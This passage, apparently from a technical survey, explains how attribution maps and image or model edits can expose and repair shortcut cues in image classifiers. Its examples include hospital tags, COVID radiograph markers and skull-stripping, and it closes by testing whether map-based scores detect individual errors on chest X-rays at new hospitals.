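Transformers also make small cues harder to locate, because methods that hide parts of the picture usually hide whole patches. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second network to produce a map with a value for every pixel. They train it directly on the deletion and insertion tests, using a smooth approximation to the pixel ranking so that training can improve it gradually. The maps follow the outlines of objects closely. Sharper maps would help an auditor find a mark a few pixels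 wide, but a neat outline looks plausible even if the network doesn't use the whole object.

### How many alarms would be right

An auditor would most like to know two rates: how often people report a problem after viewing maps from a network that uses a shortcut, and how often they do so for a sound network. None of these experiments gives these rates, and they can't be calculated from similarity scores or median ratings. A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter.

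Suppose that a company audits 100 networks, 20 of which rely on a shortcut. Maps lead the auditors to raise an alarm for 80% of those 20 and for 30% of the 80 sound networks. That makes 16 true alarms and 24 false ones:

$$\frac{0.8\times 20}{0.8\times 20+0.3\times 80}=\frac{16}{40}=40\%$$

An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 40%. But a company that discarded every network with an alarm would discard more sound networks than faulty ones. Networks without an alarm are less likely to have a shortcut, but 4 of the 60, or about 7%, still do.

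If comparing a network's maps with those of a sound network cut the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10%, there would be only 8 false alarms, and two thirds of all alarms would be correct. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% instead would help much less, because only 20 of 44 alarms, or 45%, would be correct. Studies that report only how well a method finds a planted cue therefore omit the false-alarm rate, which matters more in this calculation.

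### Detection by type of cue

In this table, a cue is "known" if the person or program judging the map knows what to look for.

| Cue | Local or diffuse | Visible in the picture | Known | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag, present | Local | Yes | Yes | Good with SHAP in Sun and colleagues' test; other methods also highlight it in sound networks |
| Hospital tag, absent from the pictures | Local | No | No | No conclusive sign of the shortcut in Adebayo and colleagues' comparison |
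| Watermark on bird photographs | Local | Yes | Yes | Best with SHAP; its absence is harder to detect than its presence |
| Bright lines on radiographs | Local | Yes | Yes | SHAP struggled; Attri-Net made them recognisable |
| Sky or bamboo background | Diffuse | Yes | No | Maps gave the background weight, but participants did not clearly reject the network |
| Blurred background | Diffuse | Barely | Yes | Poor, with similarity to the ideal map of 0.13 to 0.35 |
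| Hospital or direction of the X-rays | Diffuse | Partly | Yes | Less overlap with the expert's outline, but overlap was a poor guide to performance |
| Square or stripe on simple shapes | Local | Yes or no | Yes, from training on similar networks | Often perfect for a program on one collection; often invisible to people |
| Noise on simple shapes | Diffuse | Yes or no | Yes, from training on similar networks | Better than guessing for a program, but weaker than for local cues |

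## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the image or the model

An attribution map can highlight a hospital tag or a watermark even when the network does not rely on it, so a suspicious map only suggests what the network uses. An auditor can test this by altering the suspected cue and recording how the output changes. The test takes a few forward passes per image, and its result does not depend on whether the map was faithful.

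### Edit and compare

The auditor should first write down the suspected cue and the class it is supposed to favour. The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, such as "a feeder in the picture raises the goldfinch score". "The network uses the background" is too vague, because almost any reaction to an edit would seem to confirm it.

The next step is to remove the cue from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that lack it. As with text masking, each edit needs a control, which is an equally large edit of the same kind elsewhere in the picture. Here are invented average goldfinch scores from a network that tells goldfinches from greenfinches:

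| Pictures | Unedited | Feeder edit | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinches with a feeder | 5.0 | 3.1 (feeder painted out) | 4.6 (piece of hedge painted out) |
| Greenfinches without a feeder | −1.0 | 0.4 (feeder pasted in) | −0.9 (flowerpot pasted in) |

Painting out the feeder lowers the score by 1.9, but painting out part of the hedge lowers it by 0.4, so the feeder accounts for about 1.5. Pasting in a feeder raises the score by 1.4, or 1.3 after subtracting the effect of pasting in a flowerpot. These two estimates are close, which supports the hypothesis. If painting out the hedge had lowered the score to 3.2, the paint would have caused nearly all of the drop measured for the feeder.

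When the two directions give conflicting results, the hypothesis probably needs refining. For example, the network might respond to a bird perched on a feeder, in which case pasting a feeder into a corner would have no effect.

The auditor should also count how many predictions change. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that natural shortcuts usually coexist with valid evidence and influence a network much less than a backdoor, which is a trigger that an attacker plants in training images with false labels. A natural shortcut may therefore change many scores but few predictions.

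### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The negative radiographs came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, and the positive ones came from 408 images in scientific publications and on websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

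The networks did well on new radiographs from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a Spanish region. The drop also occurred with simpler networks and when the team counted Spanish radiographs as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts were therefore a likely explanation, but the drop did not show which shortcuts the networks used.

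The team used attribution maps and generated images. They computed the maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were the COVID-negative training radiographs. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

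The generated images came from a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to redraw negative radiographs as positive ones and the reverse. Training also requires that redrawing an image as the other class and then back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The redrawn images differed from the originals in lung opacity, a genuine sign of disease, but often also in side markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class, but because several features changed together, this could not show which of them influenced the classifiers.

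The team therefore swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive radiograph and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of $n$ control edits have a larger effect than the edit of interest, the p-value is

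$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

The reported values of 0.000999 and 0.005 mean that none of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive radiograph's output more than the marker swap did, and that four raised the negative radiograph's output more. In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive radiographs, raised the log-odds by 6.57. Four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect.

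This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, but these figures come from individual radiographs and do not show how often a marker determines the prediction. The control could also be stricter, because most random patches contain soft tissue, which lacks a marker's sharp, bright edges. Swapping markers between two positive radiographs would show whether the network responds to the marker's style or to any similar disturbance.

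Testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that also exist there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays on radiographs from outside hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a cue at both. Editing the image can expose such a shortcut if the auditor is able to change the cue.

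### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's classification

Some cues are hard to cut out because they are part of the object's shape. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, a common step in which software deletes everything except the brain from a scan. This removes irrelevant content but also creates a sharp outline that a network can learn.

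The team used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people without it, matched by age and sex. They prepared eight versions of every scan, with and without the skull, each in the original grey values and in black and white at three brightness thresholds. Converting a scan to black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter but preserves much of the brain's shape. For each version, they trained a small network up to 30 times with different splits of the data and starting weights. They also tested the networks on scans from their own local studies in Austria. The table gives the average accuracy for seven of the versions:

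| Version of the scan | Original collection (%) | Local scans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With skull, grey values | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| With skull, black and white at 27.5% | 72.7 | 51.9 |
| With skull, black and white at 41.25% | 78.0 | 69.5 |
| Brain only, grey values | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Brain only, black and white at 13.75% | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Brain only, black and white at 27.5% | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Brain only, black and white at 41.25% | 81.6 | about 68 |

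On the original collection, removing the skull raised accuracy by more than ten points, and then removing the grey values at the highest threshold barely lowered it. Shape is evidently enough to reach that accuracy. But each row describes different networks, and a network trained on black-and-white scans has to use shape. Its success doesn't prove that a network trained on grey values also relies on shape.

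The LRP maps partly fill this gap. The maps for the greyscale brain-only scans had most of their weight at the edge of the tissue. They correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with the maps for the black-and-white brains, but at no more than 0.23 with any map for scans with a skull. The higher correlations may be partly due to the sharp outline that all the brain-only scans share.

It is also debatable whether the outline counts as a shortcut, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use its volume in diagnosis. The results on local scans are a better reason for concern, because the advantage of removing the skull almost disappeared there (72.9% against 72.3%). Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping had shifted measured brain volumes between the two collections, which could explain the loss. The shift cannot fully explain the results of the black-and-white networks, because one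 of those trained on scans with the skull also fell to about 52%.

A more direct test would be to keep one trained network fixed, remove a thin layer from the outline of each brain, and compare the change in output with the change from removing the same number of points inside the brain.

### Switching off the filters that respond to a watermark

An auditor can also leave the image alone and change the network. To do this, the auditor has to find the parts that respond to the cue. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extend LRP for this purpose. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes a class score back through the network as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected filters, the units that each produce one feature map. If $\theta$ is the set of selected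 filters, the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_{j\in\theta} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

This is the basic LRP rule when $\theta$ includes all filters. If $\theta$ includes only one filter, the result is a map of where in the image that filter's evidence came from. To show what the filter responds to, the method also collects the images in which the filter was most relevant to a prediction.

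The team applied CRP to a VGG-16 network and an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The ordinary map highlighted the band containing the watermark. CRP identified the filters with the most relevance in that band, and their example pictures suggested that the network used them to detect white strokes in writing. The team then zeroed the outputs of the 20 most relevant filters, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The filters helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other evidence.

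This experiment used one photograph. Like an image edit, it needs a control. An auditor who repeats it should separately switch off 20 other filters with similar activity, because losing any 20 filters may lower the network's confidence.

Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these filters, number 361, was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. An auditor editing pictures of safes would be unlikely to discover that these other classes shared the cue.

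### Removing the cue from the representation

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, one possible repair is to delete the affected training pictures and retrain the network. Anders and colleagues object that this also deletes valid evidence, which matters most when data are scarce, and that retraining a large network can be expensive. They instead remove the cue from the network's internal values.

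They first need pictures with the cue and pictures without it. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer, and its weights give a direction $v$ that represents the cue. The method called P-ClArC then removes the signal along this direction. A simple version sets it to the average $m$ of pictures without the cue:

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a - m)\,v$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $m = 2$, and a picture with the cue has activations $a = (5, 5)$. Then $v \cdot a = 7$, so the method subtracts $(7 - 2)v = (3, 4)$, leaving $(2, 1)$. The rest of the network stays the same and needs little or no further training. A-ClArC instead adds the cue to training pictures of every class. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so further training pushes the network towards other features.

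Another type of repair, which includes GradMask, penalises attribution in the wrong places during training. Anders and colleagues warn that a network can be altered to produce quite different maps while its predictions stay the same. A clean map after such training therefore does not prove that the shortcut is repaired, and the auditor should repeat the original edits.

### Retraining on generated counterexamples

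Both versions of ClArC require someone to have identified the cue. In *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), the generated images help to find it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. An image generator alters a picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to another class.
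2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a network detects smiles partly from a copyright tag. The generator adds a tag to a serious face, and the prediction changes to "smiling", which is evidence that the network uses the shortcut. The teacher sees that the face is still serious, so the picture becomes a training example of a serious face with a tag, a kind of example that was missing from the data.

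The method can also handle cues that can't be cut out of an image, such as size. One of the team's data sets contains 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, which biologists distinguish by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a network could classify 1,235 of the pictures (82%) correctly by size alone. An attribution map would highlight the follicle whether the network relied on size or on the cells. The generated pictures initially changed the follicle's size, which exposed the cue, and after retraining they changed the cells.

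Bender and colleagues measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to each class with and without the cue. A network that used only follicle size would score 50% on this measure. RR-ClArC in the table is a later version of ClArC that retrains the network to be less sensitive to the cue's direction.

| Data set and cue | Original | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
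| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer on tissue slides, hospital | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage, size | 65.9 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best on four of the five data sets, even though only the ClArC methods received perfect information about which pictures belonged to which group. But in most experiments CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the artificial shortcut. An auditor who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. A human teacher also improved the network in the test on artificial squares, but the team considers it impractical for one person to judge thousands of pictures.

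The results depend on both the teacher's feedback and the generator. When the teacher accepted or rejected pictures at random, the network did no better than guessing. With one alternative generator, the score for squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, the score for tissue slides fell from 55.3% to 48.4%.

The table doesn't show how the repairs affect accuracy on ordinary test images, where the cue usually agrees with the label. A network that stops using a helpful cue may well become less accurate on those images, so an auditor should report that accuracy alongside the group average.

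### Where tests and repairs go wrong

Edits can leave traces, such as a visible seam around a pasted marker or a painted patch that lacks the grain of the surrounding photograph. A good control edit leaves the same kind of trace. For example, DeGrave and colleagues moved random patches to the corners where they had placed the shoulders. Generated images are riskier because a generator may alter the network's answer through changes people cannot see. It can also change several features together, in which case the auditor still needs separate edits to find out which one mattered.

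A negative result can be misleading when one shortcut can replace another. If either the side marker or the position of the shoulders is enough for a COVID-19 prediction, removing only the marker won't change the prediction. The auditor has to remove both from the same image. A network retrained without the marker may also come to rely more on the shoulders, so the auditor has reason to repeat the other tests after a successful repair.

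The training data is also harder to balance when there are several cues. With two classes and $k$ cues that are either present or absent, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. With three cues, 1,000 pictures are split into 16 groups that average about 62 pictures, and the rarest may have none. Bender and colleagues argue that generated pictures avoid this problem because they can fill empty groups. Their method worked even when the cue and the label agreed in every training picture. But in their main comparison they vary or name only one cue per data set, so it is weaker evidence about how the method handles several at once.

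A repair can also damage classes that legitimately depend on the feature. Filter 361 responds to watermarks, but the network also uses it to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Removing a direction from the representation carries a similar risk. In the numerical example above, a puma picture without a watermark might have activations $(5, 0)$, which the projection would change to $(4.4, -0.8)$.

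Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting only the affected classes, as Chormai and colleagues did when they subtracted the watermark's contribution from the "carton" score alone. The auditor has to compare accuracy class by class, because average accuracy would barely change if a repair harmed only a few classes. If a repair lowered accuracy on pumas and spider webs from 80% to 40%, average accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fall by only 0.08 points.

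## Whether a map shows that a single prediction is wrong

A network that relies on no shortcut still makes mistakes. Failure detection ranks predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without using their true labels. A hospital could use such a ranking to send the most doubtful predictions to a radiologist.

Predictions can also be ranked without maps. A classifier already outputs a probability $s_i$ for each class, and *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* (2024) lists three common measures of confidence based on these probabilities: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy, $-\sum_i s_i \log s_i$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three measures are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.80. They take almost no computation, so a score based on maps is useful only if it adds information that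 they don't provide.

Researchers compare such scores using the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the predictions left after a user discards those with the lowest scores. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Two of the three right predictions rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.67. The error rate is 0 if the user keeps only the top one or two predictions, 1/3 with the top three and 1/4 with all four. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that discarding a modest share of a deep network's predictions can greatly reduce its error rate.

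### A test at three sites

In a November 2026 preprint, Chapagai and colleagues compared how well maps and the classifier's confidence detect individual errors on chest radiographs. As far as they know, nobody had tested whether maps do this better when a classifier is used at a new hospital.

They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each test radiograph, both networks gave a yes-or-no answer for each of up to twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, for a total of 303,768 answers per network.

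A network flags a finding, meaning that it calls the finding present, when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for that finding. The team measured confidence by the distance from the threshold, which they call the decision margin:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25, and a probability of 0.31 gives only 0.05. The network flags both findings, but the second is barely above the threshold. For unflagged findings the margin is negative, and its absolute value measures the confidence. The team also recorded how much the probability changed when they gave the network a mirror image of the radiograph, as a further sign of doubt.

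Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

### Anatomical enrichment

To test maps on this scale, the team needed to reduce each one to a number that requires no label. They chose anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

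If 64% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, the enrichment is 0.64 / 0.40 = 1.6. A map with evenly spread values has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest filled 50% of the image, the same 64% would give an enrichment of 1.28.

A segmentation program outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph, and the region consists of these organs, the space between them and a narrow border. On average, it contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. Because the region includes both lungs, enrichment can be as high for a map that highlights a healthy left lung as for one that highlights a tumour in the right lung. A detector for use on new patients cannot compare the map with the tumour's location, however, because nobody knows it yet. Enrichment can still identify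 a map that highlights the shoulders or a marker in the corner.

The team computed Grad-CAM maps for every decision, and LIME and SHAP maps for the flags on up to 500 radiographs per site. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks changed completely when the team randomised the networks' final layers, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. Before the analysis, the team fixed three hypotheses:

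- for the same finding, maps concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital;
- maps of correct flags concentrate more on the chest than maps of wrong flags;
- adding enrichment to confidence improves failure detection at a new hospital.

DenseNet-121's results largely supported the hypothesis about new hospitals. Its maps concentrated less on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and did not concentrate more on it for any finding. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that something about its images has changed, but they do not reliably show whether the classifier has become worse. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 separated patients with and without the findings better than at the NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 for the same ten findings.

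### Enrichment against confidence

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. The last two columns show the results of combining several scores in a logistic model. The team fitted the model on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the other sites.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror image | The same plus enrichment |
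|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment did worse than the margin in every row and was close to chance in all but one. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, although at least about half of its flags were wrong. Rejecting flags whose maps lay mostly off the chest would therefore have missed nearly all the errors.

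Adding enrichment to the combined detector raised the AUROC by at most 0.0048 and, for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, lowered it by 0.0233. The true gain could be somewhat larger, but none of the 95% confidence intervals extends above 0.0104. Chapagai and colleagues therefore rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for a detector calibrated at the training hospital. Even a gain of that size would be tiny, because the detector would correctly order only 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag.

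In Hanoi, 57% of the 1,160 DenseNet-121 flags a doctor would see were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, whereas keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Confidence is not a good failure detector either, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.69. In the study, the maps failed to improve even on this modest baseline.

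### Why enrichment worked differently in Hanoi

At the NIH, among DenseNet-121's flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often. The combined detector therefore learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were right more often, so this rule made the detector worse.

Chapagai and colleagues describe this as a reversal between hospitals. The Hanoi result is well supported, and LIME and SHAP also went from no better than guessing at the NIH (0.496 and 0.454) to somewhat better in Hanoi (0.600 and 0.556). The NIH result is weaker because the confidence interval for enrichment alone runs from 0.468 to 0.502, which includes 0.5, and the detector gave enrichment only a small negative weight. The relation may be more accurately described as absent at the NIH and present in Hanoi. The consequence for a user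 is much the same, since a rule learned at one hospital did harm at another.

The team's main explanation is that the sites differ in which findings the network flags and how often each is wrong. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A network flags an enlarged heart 100 times, always with an enrichment of 1.9, and infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) 100 times, always with an enrichment of 1.4. If 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.80. If the error rates are swapped at another hospital, the AUROC there is 0.20. At both hospitals, enrichment can't distinguish right flags from wrong ones within either finding, because all flags for the same finding have the same enrichment.

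When the team computed the AUROC separately for each finding in the real data, the median for DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the apparent success in Hanoi disappeared. These analyses were not planned in advance and involve few flags, but they also suggest that enrichment mostly distinguished between kinds of finding.

Differences in labeling may also contribute. The NIH labels come from automatic searches of radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong are probably real findings that the report or the search missed. Panels of radiologists agreed on the labels at the other two sites. Noisy labels make every score at the NIH look worse, including the margin, but they cannot explain why enrichment also failed at Stanford.

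Enrichment did not clearly help flag errors, even when the team fitted the detector on local labels from the Hanoi radiographs. Enrichment received a positive weight, but the AUROC rose by only 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

### Why mistakes have normal maps

The image features that lead a classifier to a confident false positive are normally in the chest, as they are for a true positive. For example, a classifier may mistake a fold of skin or overlapping ribs for the edge of a collapsed lung. An accurate map of that mistake highlights a place where a doctor would look for a collapsed lung.

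DenseNet-121's class activation map only spreads the class score across the image, but enrichment depends on how the score is laid out. Among flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.15. It therefore added information that the margin lacked, but this information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

When the network does not flag a disease, by contrast, a concentrated map is a warning sign that it may have missed it. In a narrow miss, the network has often detected evidence in the right place, but not quite enough to cross the threshold. If the disease is truly absent, the network usually detects little evidence for it, and that evidence may be scattered over the image.

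Chapagai and colleagues found this for DenseNet-121. The AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values this far below 0.5 are informative if the user reverses the score. In Hanoi, a missed finding had a more concentrated map than a correct negative in about 78% of pairs. But a near miss also has a probability just under the threshold, so the margin detects it without a map. The margin's AUROC was higher than that of reversed enrichment at the NIH and in Hanoi, and practically the same at Stanford (0.697 against 0.700).

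When the team recalibrated the detector locally by fitting it with labels from the new site, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings. The gains were 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The detector fitted at the NIH had given enrichment almost no weight for DenseNet-121's missed findings, so it could not use this information at the other sites.

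A hospital that has labelled radiographs can probably make better use of them by adjusting the model's threshold. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 found less than 1% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH, but it still ranked patients with oedema well above the others, with an AUROC of 0.83. Its threshold was too high for Stanford. Lowering it would recover many of the missed cases, and the team recommends doing this before trying to detect failures with maps.

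### Locating a finding and being right about it

Enrichment measures only whether a map stays on the chest, so a map that locates the disease precisely might be a better guide. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) measured how precisely maps do this. Its benchmark, CheXlocalize, which Chapagai and colleagues also used, contains outlines that radiologists drew on the Stanford radiographs.

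Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same radiographs independently so the team could compare the maps with human performance. The team tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, on ensembles of 30 convolutional networks. They measured how much each map's brightest area overlapped the reference outline and how often its brightest pixel fell inside the outline (the hit rate). For the radiologists' hit rate, they used the single point each radiologist considered most representative of the finding.

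Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its hit rate was still 29% worse than the radiologists' on average over ten findings, and its overlap was 27% worse. It did especially badly on small or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its hit rate was 66% worse. But Grad-CAM outlined collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) better than the radiologists did.

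Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap with their own networks. On 520 findings from the benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 58% with DenseNet-121 and 38% with the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists.

A prediction can be right even when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. Saporta and colleagues' networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The team cautions that it is hard to know whether the network or the attribution method is responsible when a map highlights the wrong place.

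A map that highlights the right place does not mean that the prediction is right either, and the benchmark cannot show how often the two go together. Its main comparison uses only findings that were present and that the network detected, because an absent finding has no correct location. It therefore contains no false positives. DenseNet-121's map, for example, hit the heart in 96% of the NIH radiographs on which radiologists had marked an enlarged one. But a heart of normal size is in the same place, so a map that highlights the heart hardly helps to decide whether the heart is too big.

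Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. If precise maps mainly accompany confident predictions, the network's confidence already provides much of the information that the maps could give about whether a prediction is wrong.

Hospitals sometimes want the location of an abnormality simply to direct a doctor's attention to it. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared eight attribution methods with networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. All eight did worse, and the paper recommends using those networks when the goal is to locate an abnormality.

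### Other scores based on maps

Enrichment is only one way to summarise a map, and Chapagai and colleagues did not test others, such as the shape of the salient region or the number of separate bright spots. They also did not test whether disagreement between attribution methods signals error, although the disagreement was large. For DenseNet-121, the enrichment of LIME maps had a rank correlation of between 0.06 and 0.45 with that of the other two methods' maps. They used no methods designed for transformers, such as AttnLRP, even though Grad-CAM's maps for their transformer were close to uniform. They also had no human readers, who might notice features of a map that enrichment ignores.

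The most striking favourable result comes from *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction* (Kierdorf and Roscher, 2023). Kierdorf and Roscher trained a ResNet-18 to predict from photographs whether a cauliflower plant would be ready for harvest within three days, which is difficult because the leaves usually hide the head. They computed Grad-CAM maps for 196 validation photographs, reduced each map to 50 numbers with PCA, and sorted the maps into eight groups by a method similar to SpRAy. A group's reliability score is the share of its predictions that were wrong, so, despite the name, a high score means low reliability.

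In one group, about 95% of the predictions were wrong, and this group contained more than 70% of all the errors. Its average map showed no distinctive highlight, whereas the average maps of four other groups highlighted the centre of the plant, where the head grows. Kierdorf and Roscher then assigned each of 194 test pictures to the group with the most similar maps and reversed the prediction for every picture in the error-prone group. Accuracy on the test pictures rose from 72% to 88%.

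They did not compare the groups with the network's own confidence, which might have identified the same pictures. But confidence alone could not have justified reversing the predictions. In a task with two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%, so even the lowest possible confidence suggests that the prediction is as likely to be right as wrong. If the result holds up, the maps contained information that was missing from the confidence scores.

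But the 95% error rate is suspiciously high, because a network that finds no useful evidence in a picture should be wrong only about half the time. The paper does not specify which class the maps explain. If each map explained the true class, wrong predictions would tend to have nearly empty maps, because the network had found little evidence for that class. The groups would then depend on the true labels, which nobody has at harvest time. This is only a guess, but anyone who wants to use the method should compute the maps for the predicted class and check whether the effect remains.

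The choice of attribution method also mattered a lot. Occlusion maps were useless for detecting errors, because the share of errors was between 10% and 30% in every validation group. The validation and test pictures came from the same field and the same four days. A test on another field, with different soil, light or spacing, would be more like the move from the NIH to Hanoi.

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, use attributions in quite another way. They do not judge whether a map looks sensible. Instead, they use it to choose which parts of the picture to disturb. If $A_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$ and $x_j$ its value, the program selects the pixel with probability

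$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

and resets it to a baseline value, such as black. It produces many altered copies in this way and reports the fraction for which the predicted class stays the same. If 92 of 100 copies keep the original prediction, the attribution-based confidence is 0.92.

The idea is that some wrong predictions depend on a small set of influential pixels. In one example, an adversarial patch, a sticker designed to fool networks, makes a network classify a photograph of a sailing boat as a banana. Masking the pixels with the highest attribution often restores the right answer, while the same masking doesn't change the prediction for the photograph without the patch. Changing pixels at random would rarely affect the decisive ones, because a photograph has so many pixels.

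The method requires no training data or labels, which is an advantage at a new hospital, but it assumes the attributions are accurate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says a developer would have to justify this assumption. It also recommends a separate check on whether the system is operating in a suitable environment.

Jha and colleagues tested the score on unfamiliar pictures, such as rotated digits on new backgrounds, and on pictures altered by an attacker. The score was low where accuracy was low. This is useful evidence about new data, but ordinary mistakes are a different problem. A network that confuses a husky with a wolf because of the shape of the dog's head may keep giving the same wrong answer after the program has changed many individual pixels.

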